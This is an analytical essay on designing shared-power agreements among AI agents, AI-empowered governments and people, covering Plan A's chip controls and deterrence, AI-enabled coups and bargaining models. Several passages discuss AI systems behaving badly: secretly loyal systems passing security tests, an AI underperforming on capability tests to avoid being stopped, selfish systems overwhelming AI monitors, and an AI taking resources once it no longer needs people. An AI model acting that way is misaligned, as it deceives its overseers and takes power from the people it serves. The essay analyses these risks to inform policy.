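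Forethought proposes a cap on how much of their future share people may trade away. This would work better for individuals than for co-rulers, because courts and police protect whatever an individual has not traded, and co-rulers have no such protection. If two AI agents divided only 10 per cent of future resources, whichever agent later gained a decisive advantage could take the other 90 per cent. They would also need to agree that neither could claim the rest before a certain date.

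Forethought also mentions a limit on how much anyone may own, which could be more useful. Suppose neither co-ruler could ever hold more than 60 per cent of the resources. Even a party with an 80 per cent chance of winning a war could then gain only 10 percentage points at a review, so it would have less reason to race. But the limit would work only if an enforcer could make a very powerful party respect it.

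Voiding rules would release parties from an agreement that was badly judged. Courts already cancel some contracts because of duress, mistake or extremely unfair terms. Forethought would allow broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether their deal was a poor one. The model would have to judge the deal by what the parties could have known when they signed, not by how it turned out. Otherwise, a co-ruler that had become stronger could claim the original deal was a mistake in order to get a larger share.

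The parties would also need to decide what happens after a deal is cancelled. If cancellation returned them to open competition, the stronger one would have a strong reason to ask for it. They could instead keep the existing division until they agreed on a replacement, or return to a more modest agreement chosen in advance. Either rule would reduce the temptation to misuse cancellation, but the AI judge would become another powerful institution that somebody might try to capture.

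### A dictatorship that nobody could end

An agreement that protects each party's share would protect a dictator's share too. This objection is strongest when the agreement is reliable and permanent, which is also when it does most to prevent war. Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites Bryan Caplan's argument that communists in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A permanent agreement could rule out foreign invasion, and a dictator served by loyal AI systems would not need officials to keep believing in the regime.

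Whether such a deal makes dictatorship more common depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a democracy and a dictatorship each have an even chance of taking everything. The dictatorship would control half of the future on average without a deal, and half for certain if they agreed to an even split. The deal makes it certain that some people will live under the dictator, but it prevents a future in which everyone does.

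But if the democracy has an 80 per cent chance of winning, an even split raises the dictatorship's expected share from 20 to 50 per cent. The democracy's leaders might still sign if they were very afraid of losing. Both governments can therefore benefit from a deal that is bad for most of the people who will live under it.

These figures assume that one side would otherwise win permanently. If the rivals could coexist for a long time without a permanent deal, the dictatorship might collapse on its own. With a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of ending within a century. Another dictatorship might replace it, but a permanent deal could remove even that chance for change.

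Dividing the future only among democracies would not fully solve the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make it easier to seize power, because people could hack them or insiders could secretly instruct them. If somebody overthrew a democracy that held a permanent share, an enforcer that defended only borders would protect the new dictator.

Forethought mentions limits on how parties may use their resources, such as a ban on building weapons or committing serious wrongs. These limits and a right to move between shares would protect people only if the enforcer could look inside each share and act against its ruler. Dictators would be unlikely to accept that. The enforcer would also need more power than one that only guarded borders, so it would be more dangerous if somebody captured it.

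### What each design would mean for the long-term future

The designs differ mainly in what happens when the parties can't agree on new terms.

| Design | When the terms turn out to be a mistake | When one side becomes much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent terms | Nobody can correct them | The division holds if the enforcer does |
| Terms that expire | The parties can replace them | The stronger side can demand more, and may race beforehand |
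| Terms that continue until both agree to change them | Either side can block a correction | The weaker side keeps its share if the enforcer holds |
| A few permanent rules, with the rest open to revision | The parties can correct everything except the permanent rules | The weaker side keeps only what the permanent rules guarantee |

Permanent terms would give AI co-rulers the strongest protection against each other. They would suit agents that already knew what they wanted and trusted the enforcer completely. Everyone else would have to accept the judgement of whoever held power at the start, possibly for millions of years.

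Terms that expire would be safer while all parties are still learning, as long as none can gain a decisive advantage before the next review. If one did, joint government would probably end at that review. Austria and Hungary could renew their terms every decade because neither could suddenly become a hundred times as strong as the other. Co-rulers could make expiry less dangerous by extending the old terms automatically when talks fail, but then a tyrant who liked the old terms could refuse every change.

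A few permanent rules could protect what the parties most fear losing. Two AI agents might permanently guarantee each other's survival, a minimum share of resources and the right of people to move between their territories, while leaving taxes and the use of new technologies open to revision. They could also protect the process of change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist all sources of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would come closest to Andorra's later history, in which its residents gained the final say. AI co-rulers would have to choose to give people such a vote, and the enforcer would have to uphold it even if the co-rulers later changed their minds.

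None of these designs could easily undo a settlement in space. *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as a form of lock-in if independent groups leave for distant stars in different directions, because they might never be able to coordinate again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that sending off 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute. A co-ruler that collected even a small fraction of the Sun's energy could launch more probes than its partner could catch. To keep the division of the stars open to revision, the agents would have to ban such launches until they agreed on a division, and be able to detect a planned launch before it happened.

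## Human governments using AI compared with autonomous AI agents

Human governments will probably have to make these choices before any AI agent does. They already use AI systems and control the land where the data centres stand, whereas no AI system yet holds power in its own right. People might also share final authority with AI agents, if neither side could overrule the other. Co-rulers would have quite different supports depending on whether they were human governments, AI agents or a mix of people and AI agents.

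### The supports in each setting

| Support | AI-empowered governments | Autonomous AI agents | Humans and AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guarantor | None above the strongest, though other states can add pressure | None, unless they build one | Perhaps only another AI agent |
| Limited stakes | High, but leaders' wants have limits | Possibly unlimited | People could lose everything, while the agent might give up little |
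| Turnover | Yes, though AI could weaken it | Weak if replacements keep the same goals | Only on the human side |
| Slow shifts in power | Doubtful, but controls on chips could help | Doubtful | Power probably moves towards the agent |
| Checkable promises | Good for chips, poor for intentions | Possibly good in future | Uneven, and human promises may be the weaker ones |
| Freedom to revise | Strong while people hold office | Depends on the original terms | Later revisions probably favour the agent |

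No outsider could force the United States or China to keep an agreement about AI, but their allies and trading partners, some with nuclear weapons, could penalize a breach. Two AI agents that were stronger than everyone else would face no such penalty from outsiders. When people share power with an AI agent, another AI agent might be the only party able to make the first one keep its agreement, and people would then depend on the second agent's goodwill.

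Governments using AI could be competing for enormous gains, but their leaders are probably more cautious and easier to satisfy than an AI agent with linear utility would be. In a setting with both people and such an agent, people could lose everything they have, while the agent might have to give up little to keep them satisfied, since a tiny part of a much larger economy could make everyone rich.

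Governments that use AI still change leaders, while an autonomous AI agent's replacements may keep its goals. If people shared power with such an agent, they could not expect its replacement to be friendlier, but the agent could wait for a weak or foolish government.

A government whose AI improves quickly still needs chips and power stations, which its rivals can see and perhaps limit. AI agents would need these too, but they might also gain strength by rewriting themselves. Power would probably shift only from people toward AI agents, which gives people a reason to act early, before they lose more of it.

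Inspectors can count a government's chips but cannot tell what its leader intends, and AI agents cannot yet reliably tell what other agents intend. People could test an AI agent, but the agent cannot test a future parliament, so it may have good reason to doubt a promise that people will never shut it down.

Two governments can amend a treaty whenever both agree, but AI agents might prefer an enforcer that holds them to the original terms. People sharing power with an AI agent would probably be strongest at the beginning, so each later review of the terms could leave them with less power.

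### How Plan A would work

One of the most detailed proposals for governments is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It describes what the group thinks should happen and is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, an unofficial summary by a contributor to the project, explains that the agreement would begin with controls on advanced AI chips. Both governments would send auditors to the few companies that design or make these chips, and would let those companies sell only to licensed customers. The project expects the governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips using tracing methods like those that Scher and colleagues propose. The chips would then move to licensed sites open to the other government's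 inspectors.

Each country would keep regulating its own companies, but both would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time. This ceiling is the part most like a condominium, because neither government could lift it alone. The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips is a weakness, and the project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason it aims to finish within a decade or two.

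The plan is also meant to keep the economies from diverging in size. If two equal economies grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. The governments would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties could monitor.

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the project's supplements, recommends making nearly all research on leading AI systems public, including the code and training methods. Model weights and some training data would stay secret. Data centres used for research would send out only about a megabyte per second, to make the weights hard to smuggle out.

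| Arrangement | Rough share of new algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|
| Almost everything is public | 67% |
| Auditors inside the sites publish redacted reports | 47% |
| Researchers and auditors stay inside sealed sites | 14% |

The project prefers the leakiest arrangement because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret programmes. If anyone could study the evidence, governments would depend less on advice from the companies they regulate. Companies would also have less reason to race for algorithms they could not keep secret. The percentages are guesses, and the project says it would welcome forecasts from security experts.

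To deter cheating, each side would make its new data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, and each side's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi describes it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Plan A goes further by designing the vulnerability into the hardware. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would lose the chips they had added since signing, so neither would begin a new race with far more computing power than before.

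In *Introducing Plan A*, people would give AI systems control of the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once they were very certain that the systems had the right goals. Elected or party leaders would keep making policy, but an AI system would control the nuclear weapons and could refuse to launch them. An agreement between governments would thus lead to people sharing final authority with AI.

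The Plan A team puts the chance of something like its plan happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could make a breakdown much more dangerous because chips would keep accumulating while governments held back software. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. On the project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

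| When the agreement breaks down | Growth in computing power | Length of an explosion that would once have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

An inspector who took three days to confirm a breach might be in time in 2033 but far too late in 2040. The party in breach could also send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its model weights elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed.

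Forethought is most worried that the victim would decide not to retaliate. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. Retaliating would worsen China's position in the race, because each side would still have some older chips in storage and the American lead in computing power would rise from about 2:1 to 10:1.

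China would therefore retaliate only if it feared the race itself. Suppose China would lose 40 per cent of everything it values if it lost its data centres, and all of it if the race ended in disaster. If retaliation would certainly prevent the disaster, China should retaliate only if it thinks a disaster is more than 40 per cent likely. The loss from retaliating could be very large, because both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding.

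Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. Forethought also leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. However, new software leaks more easily than hardware, and better software may produce AI systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

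A third strong power would complicate things further. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breach.

Other critics think the plan leaves out the routine work of governing jointly. Samuels advised co-rulers to agree at the start on who decides when they disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that Plan A has no such procedure. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve of it and American ones don't, and the dispute ends with the two presidents threatening each other until Xi gives way. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose agreement would be better than none, and that the project would gladly adopt a better procedure.

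The same critic doubts that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending on them less than its rival's did.

China might not want the agreement. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. Privacy is another concern, since governments could monitor most use of AI. The plan's limits would guarantee full privacy for only about a millionth of the computing power. Plan A's author said the plan would still work reasonably well if that share were much larger.

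In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places and ignores their interests as sovereign states. A host government could demand a lot in return, or refuse to let a foreign power bomb its territory. Friedman also doubts that making both sides vulnerable would make them stable.

### Where US-China talks stand

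The US and Chinese governments have begun talking about AI, though on a much smaller scale than Plan A would require. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of early October, the next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

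IFP, an American think tank, had already urged the United States to use talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

Kokotajlo does not think an agreement has to start with a grand treaty. In interview extracts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares Plan A to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Officials were in constant contact about supplies and military plans even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Axios' *First look* mentions obstacles at home, including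 a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety.

The wartime comparison also shows how such cooperation can end. The two allies had a common enemy until 1945, and their joint rule of Germany broke down within three years of victory. Fear of losing control of AI might similarly unite two governments until one of them believed it could keep control.

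### Leaders who no longer need soldiers

Turnover and domestic opposition can help sustain shared control among governments because rulers need other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove this restraint. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only the leader. The head of an AI project might build systems secretly loyal to him or her, which could pass security tests and later take part in a coup. A few officials might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

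Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey an illegal order, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12 per cent. Twenty copies of one AI system would probably make the same choice, so the chance that all of them obeyed could be close to 90 per cent. But if the system reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse, which no one could expect of 20 human officers.

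Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse, test their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the independence that separate commanders provide. Plan A's transparency could also help, because American and Chinese monitors would record how companies trained each leading system. That protection would fail if both governments agreed to hide something from everyone else.

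Kokotajlo sees this danger as a reason for Americans to support an agreement. He points out that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to win a domestic political struggle, but superintelligence would be very effective in one.

A leader with loyal AI systems would also be a different kind of co-ruler, because people at home could not easily remove the leader or object if the leader broke an agreement. If AI also extended the leader's life, the entries for AI-empowered governments would start to resemble those for autonomous AI agents, even though a human still gave the orders.

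### One AI system serving two governments

Two governments might build one AI system to act for both, such as a joint enforcer or an agency that manages shared resources, instead of each using its own. The obvious design, giving each government's goals a fixed weight such as half each, is generally not the best one if the governments begin with different beliefs about the world, as Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters*.

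They call a policy optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges by its own beliefs. Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5, and they disagree about whether an event will happen. A puts its probability at 0.9 and B at 0.3. If the event happens, the system multiplies each weight by the probability that party gave it:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

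B: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The weights must add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum, which gives A 0.45/0.60 = 75 per cent and B 25 per cent. If the event does not happen, the weights before dividing are 0.5 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.7, which gives A 12.5 per cent and B 87.5 per cent.

Both parties like this arrangement at the start because it works like a bet. A expects to finish with an average weight of 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 68.75 per cent, and B, using its own forecast, expects the same average for itself. Each is willing to give up influence in the future it thinks unlikely in exchange for more in the future it thinks likely. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would not change.

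The weights could become very unequal. After another event with the same forecasts, A would have 90 per cent of the weight, and after a third, about 96 per cent. Forecasting well does not make a party's goals better, so a cruel government with accurate beliefs could gradually take control from a kind one with inaccurate ones.

The division of resources also depends on the governments' utility functions, not just their weights. If both have logarithmic utility, a system that gives A a weight of 75 per cent and B a weight of 25 per cent divides resources 75 to 25. If both have linear utility in the same units, it gives everything to A, because each unit adds more to the weighted total when A receives it. In the linear case, a small difference in forecasting could therefore leave one government with nothing.

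Governments would probably hesitate to sign such an agreement, and the loser might try to leave. They could set a minimum weight for each side, which would protect them from a run of bad forecasts but make the deal look worse to both at first. They would also have to stop either side from causing the events it had predicted. Comparing evidence before signing could reduce the problem by bringing their beliefs closer.

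### What people could bargain with

If people shared power with an AI agent that did not care about them, they would need some way to influence it. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that, as AI becomes more capable, people cannot rely on its need for human workers, institutions or infrastructure to give it a reason to treat them well.

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People's welfare from a share x is

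1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. AI raises s, and people then need only a share of 1/s to be as well off as before. If resources become five times as productive, 20 per cent is enough.

The AI produces its full output only if people receive enough to keep supplying what it needs. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of that output. If θ is 0, the AI depends on people completely, and if θ is 1, it does not need them. An AI that does not care about people will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources in exchange for their cooperation, because their cooperation adds only that much.

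If θ is 0.7, the AI will pay up to 30 per cent, so people can get the 20 per cent they need to stay as well off as before. If θ is 0.9, it will pay at most 10 per cent, and trade alone cannot give them enough. This limit does not depend on how capable the AI is.

People have another source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Let γ be the damage as a share of what the AI could produce at full strength. An uncaring AI will leave people at least as well off as before only if

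1 − θ + γ is at least 1/s.

With θ at 0.9, people could still get their 20 per cent if γ were 0.15. But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, γ would fall to 0.015 and the deal would fail.

People may not get a good deal from an AI even when one is possible. Bargaining only ensures that each side does no worse than it would if the talks failed. If a conflict would destroy 40 per cent of people's former welfare, an AI with a very strong bargaining position could leave them with little more than the remaining 60 per cent, unless it had to give them more to keep them working. Both sides would accept these peaceful terms, but people would be worse off than if the AI had never existed.

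Once the AI no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them, their welfare depends on how much it cares about them. Let α be the weight the AI gives to human welfare and κ its output per unit of resources. If people need 20 per cent, α must be at least

0.2κ/(0.2κ + 0.63).

| AI capability (κ) | Minimum weight on human welfare (α) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two sides' welfare and on the assumption that people always need the same share. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's, the minimum would stay at 0.24.

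Competition among AI systems creates another difficulty. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people 20 per cent of the resources, selfish systems keep everything, and systems that keep more spread faster. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is only 15 per cent, so the selfish systems still spread. An average penalty above 20 per cent would stop them. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, even that penalty could stop working once too many monitors had become selfish.

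Some of Mohseni's results apply directly to agreements between governments. If an AI can buy what it needs from either of two identical suppliers, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. The United States and China would therefore have more leverage over an AI agent if they controlled chips jointly than if they competed to sell it chips. The two governments would hold that leverage, and their citizens would have no guarantee that it was used for their benefit.

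Plan A's ceiling on capabilities could also backfire. An AI system that expects people to stop it for being too capable has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it wishes them harm. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to stop solely on capability.

The conclusion rests on assumptions that the model does not prove. Mohseni assumes that, as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain more effectively, harm people more in a conflict and suffer relatively less harm itself. The claim that it would eventually have to care about people almost perfectly also requires an AI whose demand for resources keeps growing. The result about selfish systems depends on the assumption that systems that keep more resources spread faster.

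The assumption about independence seems likely to hold if robots can run the whole supply chain for chips, although new kinds of work for people might keep appearing. The history of horses is discouraging, because most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

Mohseni mostly treats the AI systems as one party, but two evenly matched AI agents might both want human allies, because even a weak ally could decide a close contest. Competition for human labour raises what people can earn only up to the value of what they add. That value might be large in a war between AI agents, which Mohseni's model does not include. People's value as allies would protect them only while the agents remained rivals of similar strength.

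### Trade and legal rights for AI agents

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more hopeful case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which begins with a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI systems have conflicting goals, each side would be safer disabling the other first, whatever the other plans, but both would be better off at peace. Promises might not help, because an AI system that cannot own property or sue has little reason to believe that people will pay what they owe it.

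One proposal for making people safer from AI systems is to let those systems make contracts, own property and bring claims for damage, as companies can. Legal protection against cruelty, which some animals have, would do little for people's safety because it would give neither side much to gain from the other. Economic rights would allow many small trades, and an AI system that attacked people would lose all future trades with them. The argument resembles the belief that trade between countries makes war less likely.

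Suppose an AI agent gains 1 unit a year from trade and gives each year a weight of 0.95 relative to the one before. Continuing to trade is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units to it. If it could seize 15 units by attacking but would lose the trade, it should keep trading. If trade becomes worth only 0.5 units a year, the total falls to 10 and attacking becomes the better choice. Mohseni's objection is essentially that the gains from trading with people disappear as the AI stops needing them.

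The disagreement is partly about which AI systems to consider. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable ones, which they accept "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal could work well for an agent that is weaker than the state, because the state can guarantee contracts by having its courts enforce them against both the agent and the people who trade with it. Once an AI agent shares final authority with people, no court can bind both, so their agreement has to be self-enforcing.

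An AI agent that no longer needs people might also have no reason to hurt them. Mohseni accepts this if the agent can get what it wants without taking anything people have. Even without violence, people could still lose out if the agent outbid them for land and energy.

Trade could also weaken AI agents' dependence on people, which makes trade safe. An agent could use money earned from people to buy robots and chip factories until it no longer needed human suppliers. Governments that granted AI agents economic rights might therefore want to keep a few things off the market and settle the agents' long-term obligations while people still controlled something the agents could not get elsewhere.
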